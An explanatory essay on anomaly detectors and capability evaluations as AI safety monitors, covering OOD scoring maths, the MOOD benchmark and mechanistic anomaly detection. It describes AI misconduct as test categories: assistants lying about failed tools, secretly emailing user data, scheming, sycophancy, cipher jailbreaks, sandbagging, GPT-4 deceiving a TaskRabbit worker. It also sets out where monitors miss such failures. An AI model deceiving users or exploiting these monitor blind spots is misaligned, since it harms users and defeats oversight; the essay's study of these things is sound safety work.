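# Anomaly detection and capability evaluations as safety tools for neural networks

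## What the two tools do and the terms they need

Developers of artificial neural networks use anomaly detection and capability evaluation to look for danger in their own systems. In anomaly detection, a program compares each new case with a reference set of normal cases and flags the ones that differ too much. A case can be an input, an output or the internal state of the network. In a capability evaluation, testers push a model to do its best at a task, usually a dangerous one such as breaking into a computer, to try to find out what it can do. Developers need these methods because they cannot tell from a network's design how it will behave.

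### Neural networks and unfamiliar data

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as an image or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations differ with every input, so they carry information about how the network processed that input.

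Training sets the weights. A program runs examples (the training data) through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times. Developers first train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then train them further on examples of good and bad conversations.

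No one writes down rules for how a trained neural network should behave. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with ordinary software, which programmers write as explicit instructions. According to the paper, a network runs on weights that people cannot interpret, and its developers test it on specific cases, which is a poor way to learn about the cases they did not try. Training pushes the network's outputs toward the right answers on the training data, but its answers on other data are whatever the weights happen to produce. These are usually good when the new data resembles the training data. On out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike the training data, the network can fail badly with no outward sign.

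Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits. It got about 1.7% of its test images wrong. They then gave it random noise. The classifier could only answer with one of the ten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% on the noise.

Safety monitors have the same weakness. Developers often run a chatbot alongside a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on data in which the assistant's calls to outside software always worked and were labelled "safe". They then tested it on conversations in which a call failed, or the software did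 not exist, and the assistant deceived the user about it. The guard model caught 90.8% of harmful conversations of the kind in its training data, but only 0.6% of the conversations with this deception.

### Two questions about one model

Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to release it as an assistant that can search the web, run code, send email and keep the user's to-do list. The company wants to know what the model could do at its best and, once people are using it, whether a given case is unlike those the company has checked.

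Capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. Before release, testers might give the model a practice computer system with a hidden weakness and see whether it can break in, allowing it tools and repeated attempts. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. Testing is necessary because nobody chose the model's abilities one by one, and even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why a model acquires new ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which Google had said it would act. The model reached none of them, but its ability to help with cyberattacks had risen significantly over earlier Gemini models, so Google began to test more often and sped up its work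 on safeguards.

The company also starts work on the anomaly detector before release. It collects a reference set of conversations it has checked and decides how unusual a new one must be to raise an alarm. After release, the detector scores live conversations. If a user connects the assistant to a tool whose error messages never came up in training, the score should rise, and the company can block the reply or send the conversation to a person for review.

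A guard model needs labelled examples of harm, so on its own it could miss harm that doesn't resemble them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that unsafe conversations after release may look very different from the labelled ones. An anomaly detector can work with only examples of normal use. The same approach can be applied to traffic as a whole. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a safety classifier's scores over time and raises an alarm when new inputs stop resembling those its developers used to calibrate the classifier.

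Capability evaluation also continues after release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended fresh tests when a developer trains a released model further or gives it more tools in ways that could raise the risk. It also recommended that developers design new tests around behaviour that monitoring reveals. If the detector flags a strange conversation, developers can turn it into a capability test within days.

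That link is useful, but neither method can replace the other. If the tests show that the assistant can write working attack code, the company knows what a criminal could get out of it, but not which of today's conversations, if any, involves a criminal. If the detector has run for a month without an alarm, the assistant may still be able to write the attack code. Perhaps nobody asked for it, or somebody asked in such ordinary programming terms that the score stayed low. Capability tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test, and Shevlane and colleagues list unforeseen paths to harm among the limits of their own proposal. A detector can react to something nobody imagined, but the company learns only that it is unusual.

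### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector gives each case an anomaly score, higher for more unusual cases, and flags every case above a threshold. To judge how well this works, testers need cases whose true nature they already know. Here are invented results for 10,100 conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

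Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both, or leaves one unchanged, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Feng and colleagues compare monitors by their recall at a 1% false positive rate, and the guard-model figures above come from that set-up.

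Accuracy is misleading when one kind of case is much more common than the other, as Hendrycks and Gimpel warned. The detector in the table classifies 9,940 of the 10,100 conversations correctly, or 98.4%, but a detector that never flagged anything would get about 99.0% right. The same imbalance explains why 100 of the 140 alarms in the table are false even though the false positive rate is only 1%.

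The usual measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three anomalous cases score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1, which makes twelve pairs. The 9 is higher than all four normal scores, the 6 is higher than three and the 3 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

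Suppose the developer can tolerate no false alarms. The threshold then has to be at least 7, and the detector catches one anomaly out of three. A detector can have a respectable AUROC but poor recall at the threshold a company would use.

### Unusual and harmful are different things

An anomaly score measures distance from a reference set, not harm. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and their guard model flagged none of them. When they added a detector based on the network's activations, the combination flagged 98.4%, although they had set its threshold so that it flagged only 1% of familiar harmless conversations. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the figure fell to 7.6%. Because the score depends on the reference set, the same conversation can be an anomaly for one company and routine for another.

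Harm can also look routine, as when a user asks in plain English for help with a well-known scam. A guard model is the better tool for catching such familiar harm. New kinds of harm that resemble normal use are harder to catch. For example, when the assistant lies about a failed tool call, the lie may take up only a few words in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation. Adding the activation-based detector raised recall on the conversations about failed or missing tools from 0.6% to only 2.7%. Average recall over the seven kinds of unfamiliar harm in the study rose from about 31% to about 38% (the paper's own averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also count the familiar kind of harm). This is a real gain, but more than half of the harmful conversations still went undetected.

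Detectors may not measure unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many common ones measure either the model's uncertainty or a distance between internal features, and that neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. For instance, a model can be uncertain about a familiar case because the case is hard.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

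*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the other basic distinction informally: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. If the company's assistant can write attack code but always declines when asked, it has the capability and a propensity to refuse. A tester who sees only the refusal has learned only about the propensity, and someone who rewords the request or retrains the model may still get the code.

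The two also need different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing for the chance that a test taker succeeds at a task:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always improves it. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one (in simplified form):

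P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve rises and then falls because a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10. Both do worse on average than if they had chosen the 50% chance of $30, however good they are at arithmetic.

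A propensity can also keep a capability from showing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted a model's success better than either alone.

One reason safety tests put so much weight on capability is caution. Shevlane and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Another reason is that propensities are harder to establish. A single successful break-in proves that the assistant can break in, though a failed attempt proves much less. No comparable observation proves that it never would, since it might behave differently in a setting nobody tried. A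 chatbot's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown.

### Where the two tools came from

Statisticians looked for outliers long before neural networks were widely used. For modern networks, the usual starting point is the 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They showed that a classifier's confidence score is misleading on its own, but tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so a simple detector can use it to flag unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on small colour photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles, the detector distinguished those photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did far worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the familiar data. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts,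 the AUROC was 0.61.

In a 2021 research agenda for machine learning safety, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped anomaly detection and capability evaluations under "monitoring". They wanted anomaly detectors to warn human operators of hazards and catch new forms of misuse, with high recall and few false alarms, since people who get too many alarms stop responding to them. They also called for detectors that could help separate harmless nuisances from real hazards.

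The same heading covered hidden abilities. Larger versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, turned out to be able to do arithmetic, though nobody had explicitly taught them to. Users of another model discovered after its release that its pictures improved markedly if they added "generated by Unreal Engine" to their request. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore urged large research groups to scan their models for hazardous abilities. They already worried that a future system might conceal some of its abilities, which testers now call sandbagging.

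Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, turned that suggestion into a programme in 2023. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere and pay for its own computing). They wanted the results to inform decisions about whether to train a model further, release it or guard it more closely. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In the GPT-4 tests, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs.

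Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), gave results on hacking, self-proliferation, persuasion and situational awareness. The stronger models could solve entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. Agents built on them did not come close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks. The situational awareness tests checked whether a model could notice and alter the computer systems around it. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues published a wider study of Gemini models, which *ANCHOR* (2026) describes as covering five domains: persuasion and deception; cybersecurity; self-proliferation; self-reasoning; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *ANCHOR* also criticises such work for testing abilities in isolation, in scenarios that researchers designed, which leaves open how a model would combine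 them in the real world.

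## Scoring how unusual an input or output is

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 detector uses only the probabilities that a classifier already produces. Later detectors use the raw numbers from which those probabilities are computed, the activations inside the network, how predictable a text is, or how much several networks disagree. Each relies on an assumption about how networks respond to unfamiliar cases.

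### Scores from a classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier gives every class a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing the results by their sum. If f_c is the logit for class c, its probability is

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes k. The 2016 detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the largest of these. A low value suggests a strange input, so its negative serves as the anomaly score. The hope is that a classifier trained on cats and dogs will hesitate over an aeroplane.

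A classifier's top softmax probability often stays high on unusual inputs, because softmax exponentiates the logits and can turn a small lead into near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their handwritten-digit classifier images of printed letters, its top probability averaged 92%, compared with 86% on the digits it misclassified. The top probability still separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.85, because it was usually even higher for ordinary digits.

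Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. For example, two inputs with logits (5, 1, 0) and (15, 11, 10) both get a top probability of about 0.976 because the gaps between their logits are identical, even though the second input produced a much stronger response.

The maximum logit keeps that difference. It is 5 for the first input and 15 for the second, so a detector that uses it treats the first as more unusual. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that this simple score beat earlier methods on large image collections with thousands of classes, on pictures containing several objects and on road scenes. One plausible reason is that some classes are similar. Suppose a clear photograph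 of a dog gets logits of (12, 12, 0) because two breeds look alike. Its top probability is only 0.5, so the softmax score rates it as far more unusual than the input with logits (5, 1, 0), while the maximum logit rates it as less unusual.

A third score, called energy, uses all the logits. The general formula, which appears in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), is

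E(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_k / T)

The temperature T controls how much the smaller logits count. As T shrinks towards zero, the energy approaches the negative of the maximum logit. With T = 1, the energies of the two inputs are about −5.02 and −15.02. A higher energy indicates a more unusual input, so the first input is again the suspicious one.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows that the top softmax probability does not reflect the overall level of the logits. The logarithm of that probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy. If one input has a maximum logit of 5 and an energy of −5.025, and another has 15 and −15.025, both sums are −0.025, the logarithm of 0.976. In the paper's own example, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

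Energy also has a theoretical motivation. If the sum of the exponentials is proportional to how common an input is, then the energy is the negative logarithm of that frequency, up to a constant, as *FEVER-OOD* (2024) sets out. But ordinary classifier training doesn't tie the level of the logits to how common an input is, so any relationship between them is a by-product. Training depends only on the probabilities, so raising all the logits for one input by ten leaves the training error unchanged.

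That may be why the ranking of these scores changes from one test to another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a University of York review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), cites a comparison by Averly and Chao that included all three. No score was best on every dataset and network, but the plain softmax probability did best overall. All three scores can also miss the same unusual input. If an image of an aeroplane happens to have the features the network uses to tell dogs from cats, the "dog" logit can be large, and then all three scores look normal.

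### Distances between activations

A detector can also use the activations that feed the last layer. If each activation is a coordinate, every input is a point, and the familiar inputs form a cloud of points. The anomaly score is the distance from a new input's point to this cloud.

Ordinary distance works badly here because the cloud is usually wider in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

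D(x) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here z is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average over familiar inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Suppose there are only two activations, unrelated to each other and centred on zero, with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 3/2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 2) has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4. The second point is more unusual, even though it is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, because familiar inputs vary less in that direction. If the activations follow a bell curve, about 13% of familiar inputs lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the centre along the first axis, and only about 1 in 16,000 lie 4 or more from it along the second. For a classifier, the common version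 computes a separate centre for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one.

The bell-curve assumption can fail badly. If the familiar inputs sit in two tight groups, at −5 and 5 on a line, their average is 0, so a new point at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no familiar input is near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem. The detector stores the activations of the reference set and measures how far the new point is from the closest one, or from the tenth closest so that a single stray example cannot make a strange input look normal. The point at 0 now gets a score of about 5. Hodge and colleagues note that this method makes no assumption about how the reference activations are distributed, but warn that unsupervised detectors of this kind often work poorly with very large reference sets or many dimensions. The problem of unequal spread also returns unless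 the developer rescales the activations first.

Both distances can flag an unusual input only if the network maps it far from familiar ones. If the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same point as a familiar one, any score computed from that point will be the same for both.

### Perplexity and disagreement

Text offers another signal. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how badly it predicted a whole text:

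perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) )

The sum runs over the n tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. To get an anomaly score, developers first train the model on normal conversations, so that it predicts other conversations less well.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a short anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half. If five of them instead have a probability of one in a thousand, perplexity rises from 2 to only about 2.34. If forty of them instead have a probability of one in ten, perplexity rises to about 2.76, even though each of those tokens is much less surprising. A gushing tone throughout a reply can therefore raise perplexity more than one shocking phrase.

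The last method trains several networks on the same data from different starting weights. They should agree on familiar inputs, since all of them learned the right answers there, and may disagree elsewhere. A standard identity separates this disagreement from ordinary uncertainty:

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose two networks each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50%. The average prediction and each network's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The picture may just be blurred. Now suppose one network gives "cat" 90% and the other gives "dog" 90%. The average is still 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement, which suggests that the networks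 learned different rules that conflict on this picture.

An ensemble takes several times as much computation to run as a single network, and its members may make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles acceptable for checks before release and for systems with low safety demands, but insufficient for most safety-critical systems in operation.

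### MOOD, a test on failures the monitor has never seen

Most research on these scores used image classifiers. Feng and colleagues built the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark to test whether the scores help monitor language models. The guard-model figures in the previous section come from this benchmark. Testing was difficult because existing guard models have already learned from vast collections of unsafe conversations, so a tester can hardly know what would be new to them. Any new failure the tester finds may also end up in the next version's training data.

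To solve this, Feng and colleagues trained new guard models on deliberately narrow data. The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They took the users' messages from an existing dataset and had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, which a second model then graded. The guard models may also train on 533,620 ordinary instruction-following examples, but not on any other safety data.

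The test set then covers seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out. In four of them the whole situation is unusual:

- In jailbreaks, the user gets round a model's safety training, for instance by writing a harmful request in a simple cipher.
- In false tool reports, the assistant claims success after a tool has failed, or pretends that a missing tool exists.
- In hidden tool use, it does something behind the user's back. In one example the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant first emails the user's data to somebody else.
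- In insecure code, it writes a working program with a security hole.

In the other three, the assistant gives an unusual reply to an ordinary message. It may reveal a hidden harmful plan in its written reasoning (scheming), flatter the user absurdly (extreme sycophancy) or give advice that subtly steers the user into harm (controlling).

A language model checked samples of the training data for each kind of failure. It usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of these to mistakes by the checker. The highest figure was 7.8%, for controlling replies, which the guard models also caught most often, so this kind of failure may have been less new to them than the others. The underlying language models had also been trained on enormous amounts of text before the experiment, some of which probably described all seven kinds of failure. The counterargument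 is that guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from the later, labelled training.

To combine a guard model with an anomaly detector, the experiment adds their scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard model's outputs were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harm at a 1% false positive rate, which gives the detector as much influence as possible without that loss. They did not use the unseen failures to choose λ. To combine perplexity with Mahalanobis distance, they put both on a common scale and averaged them.

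These are the recall figures for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google with 9 billion weights, at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations:

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
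| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's headline result is the rise in average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include familiar harm, where recall could not fall because of how λ was chosen. On the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rose by about 8 percentage points, and jailbreaks account for more than two fifths of that gain. The benefit was smaller at a stricter false positive rate of 0.5%, where the best combination averaged 36.0% over all eight sets, against 33.7% for the guard model alone.

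### Why some failures stayed invisible

Recall on insecure code and on both kinds of tool deception stayed close to zero. Perplexity fails here because of the averaging described above. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant runs a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are unusual, and the many ordinary ones outweigh them in the average. In a sycophantic reply, the flattery runs through the whole text, so many tokens contribute to the score. In the three weakest rows, Mahalanobis distance did better alone than when combined with perplexity, probably because averaging in an uninformative score weakened an informative one.

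To see what Mahalanobis distance detected, the researchers plotted activations from a guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B, a larger language model from Alibaba. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The kinds of failure farthest from the line, such as insecure code, had the largest relative gains in recall, but they started from very low levels. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on sycophancy, which lay close to the line, rose from 55.7% to 62.2%.

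Recall depended heavily on which model the activations came from. With the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation, average recall over all eight sets was 44.8%. With activations at the same token from the original language model, before it was trained to judge safety, the average was 39.4%, barely above the guard model's recall without a detector.

Two other approaches did poorly. An ensemble of five guard models, which took the highest of their five scores, averaged 37.1% recall, slightly less than a single guard model. The five models' outputs were so similar that there was little disagreement to exploit. The researchers also asked instruction-following models to grade each conversation from 0 to 100 against written principles. At a 1% false positive rate, average recall was 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the five other models tested. Gemma sometimes gave safe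 conversations very low grades too, so the threshold had to be set extremely low to limit false positives.

A small guard model with both detectors can do as well as a much larger one without them. A guard model built on Qwen2.5 1.5B with both detectors averaged 36.7%, while one built on Qwen2.5 32B, which is more than 20 times larger, averaged 36.0% without them. On the seven unseen kinds alone, the figures are 29.9% and 28.5%. The smaller model would therefore appeal to a company that pays for every conversation it monitors. The result did not hold in the Gemma family, where the smallest model with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the largest guard model alone averaged 40.4%. Adding both detectors to the largest model raised its average only to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model.

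Another possible remedy is broader training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a guard model on six of the seven unseen kinds and measuring recall on the seventh. Some improvement would come from similarity alone, since a model that has seen one kind of tool deception should recognise another more easily. So they compared the result with the combined recall of six separate guard models, each trained on one of the six kinds. On the 9-billion-weight Gemma model, training on all six kinds together gave much higher recall for scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool use (40.7% against 23.5%). It made almost no difference for sycophancy and was worse for jailbreaks. For insecure code, recall was still only 1.9%. Broad training data is worth having, but a developer can't count on it to catch a new kind.

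### What the Swahili test cost and how far the fix goes

The Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, or 7.6% when its reference set included 20 Swahili examples. The guard model with perplexity flagged 10.9% of the same conversations, and its average recall was nearly as high as the Mahalanobis combination's (43.1% versus 44.8%). Using both detectors together raised the false alarm rate to 97.8%. A developer who expects many unfamiliar but harmless users might reasonably prefer perplexity alone with the guard model and accept slightly lower recall.

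Adding the 20 examples left average recall unchanged at 44.8%, so the repair seems to have almost no downside. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have confirmed that the conversations are harmless. I would accept this only for anomalies that come in large, recognisable groups, such as a language. A reviewer can collect 20 Swahili conversations in a morning, but a one-off anomaly has no similar examples to collect. MOOD also has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so nobody knows whether the detector would still flag them after learning that Swahili is normal.

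### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li and colleagues think that better formulas will not fix most of these detectors, because classifiers are not trained to learn what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to separate cats from dogs during training, and its activations for dogs almost completely overlapped those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

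Distance can miss a relevant difference in the activations because it also counts irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images hurt with others. A developer therefore cannot choose the directions in advance for an unknown failure.

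Confidence scores can wrongly flag a hard case as unfamiliar, such as a photograph that has several right labels because it shows several objects. Even more often, they failed to flag unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, they missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks. Li and colleagues report a similar problem with text. At the same setting, the confidence scores of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. However, one of those datasets poses the same task with different sentences, so the model's confidence there may well have been justified.

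The simplest reply from defenders of these detectors is to combine distance with confidence, on the theory that each will correct the other's mistakes. This helped on some datasets and had no effect on others. It cannot distinguish two inputs with the same activations, because the network computes its logits from those activations, so both inputs get the same confidence too.

Another reply is to show the network examples of unfamiliar data during training. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give equal probabilities to every class on a collection of outside examples:

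error = error on familiar data + α · (distance from equal probabilities on outside data)

This improved the detection of most new kinds of image, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outside examples. It also made the network too uncertain, and accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes, which a good classifier should still recognise. A variant adds an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained such a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice.

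Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble reflects a lack of knowledge, so it seems a more principled score. But as the networks train on more familiar data, they converge on the same solution and the disagreement disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Li and colleagues say that larger networks with broader training help. However, on their hardest comparison, no method based on the activations of the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, could bring the error down to 5%.

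The last approach is to drop classifiers and train a model to estimate directly how probable an input is, which is also the idea behind perplexity. But a detector should compare how likely the input is under normal conditions with how likely it is under some other source, and this model estimates only the first. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a better model of normal data makes a worse detector. Familiar points follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar points follow one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar points gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar, and it reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left, gives higher anomaly scores to points farther to the right and reaches about 0.92.

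I find the objection convincing as an explanation of the near-zero rows in MOOD. Feng and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that a guard model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter during training. Such a model may fail to detect insecure code as unusual for the same reason that the network trained only on cats may fail to detect a dog.

This problem matters less for the practical use of these scores. A safety monitor has to catch more harm for a tolerable number of false alarms, which it can do without establishing where a conversation came from. On MOOD the imperfect scores did that, most clearly for jailbreaks. The guard model's activations also worked better there than those of the original language model, even though the original presumably retained more distinctions. Training on harm may have emphasised the directions that matter for safety, and so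 done some of the selection that Li and colleagues say a developer cannot do in advance. If so, the detector should work best on new failures that have something in common with old ones, which is roughly what the table shows.

### What safety engineers ask of a detector

Hodge and colleagues take a safety engineering approach, with self-driving cars and robots in mind. They recommend that, before anyone builds a detector, engineers write down the conditions in which the system is supposed to operate, such as the heaviest rain or strongest wind, because safety claims apply only within those limits. The requirement for the detector should then be a checkable number, such as a given recall at a given false positive rate, rather than a promise that it will be "robust". MOOD's recall at a 1% false positive rate has the right form, but the benchmark does not set a minimum recall for release.

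In the review's scheme, that level is one factor in deciding whether to release the system. Testing the detector may reveal regions where the model performs badly or where training data was sparse. Engineers can then collect more data or narrow the permitted conditions. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be switching off a tool until the reference set includes examples of its failures.

The review also criticises researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still make an error that leads to an accident. Hodge and colleagues would rather have few missed anomalies than a high AUROC, but they recognise that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

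They also want detectors to ignore differences that have nothing to do with the task. They cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but a typical network becomes uncertain there. The Mahalanobis detector had the same problem with Swahili conversations, which were in a new language but as harmless as the earlier ones. To distinguish novelty that matters to the task from novelty that doesn't, a detector would need information about what the system is for, and none of the seven scores uses any.

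Detectors also need to be fast. A car has to react at once, so engineers need to know the longest time a detector could take, but Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times. Different alarms also call for different responses. A blurred road sign and a sign the car has never seen are both unfamiliar, but cleaning the camera will help only with the blurred one.

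## Detecting unusual causes inside the model

The detectors described so far measure how different a case looks, so they can flag a harmless conversation in Swahili and may miss a wrong answer that resembles many right ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) instead tries to measure whether the model produced an output in the way it usually produces outputs of that kind. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the idea from early on, described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing in advance what form it will take.

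### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center set out the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the task of getting a model to report what it has worked out.) In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner has many past cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. The model now predicts that the diamond will appear again. The predicted images would look the same if a robber swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the cameras, so checking them cannot reveal a theft.

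ARC proposed explaining why the model predicts a diamond in the trusted cases, then checking whether the same explanation covers the new case. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. If the robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the old explanation no longer applies, even if the copy matches the diamond atom for atom.

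A MAD detector compares how the model processes inputs, so an input need not look odd to be flagged. ARC points out that a model could handle an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally. In principle, the detector could ignore the Swahili conversations. It might also catch a model that answers honestly in training because honesty keeps it in use, then lies after release to serve a hidden goal. Developers could shut such a model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

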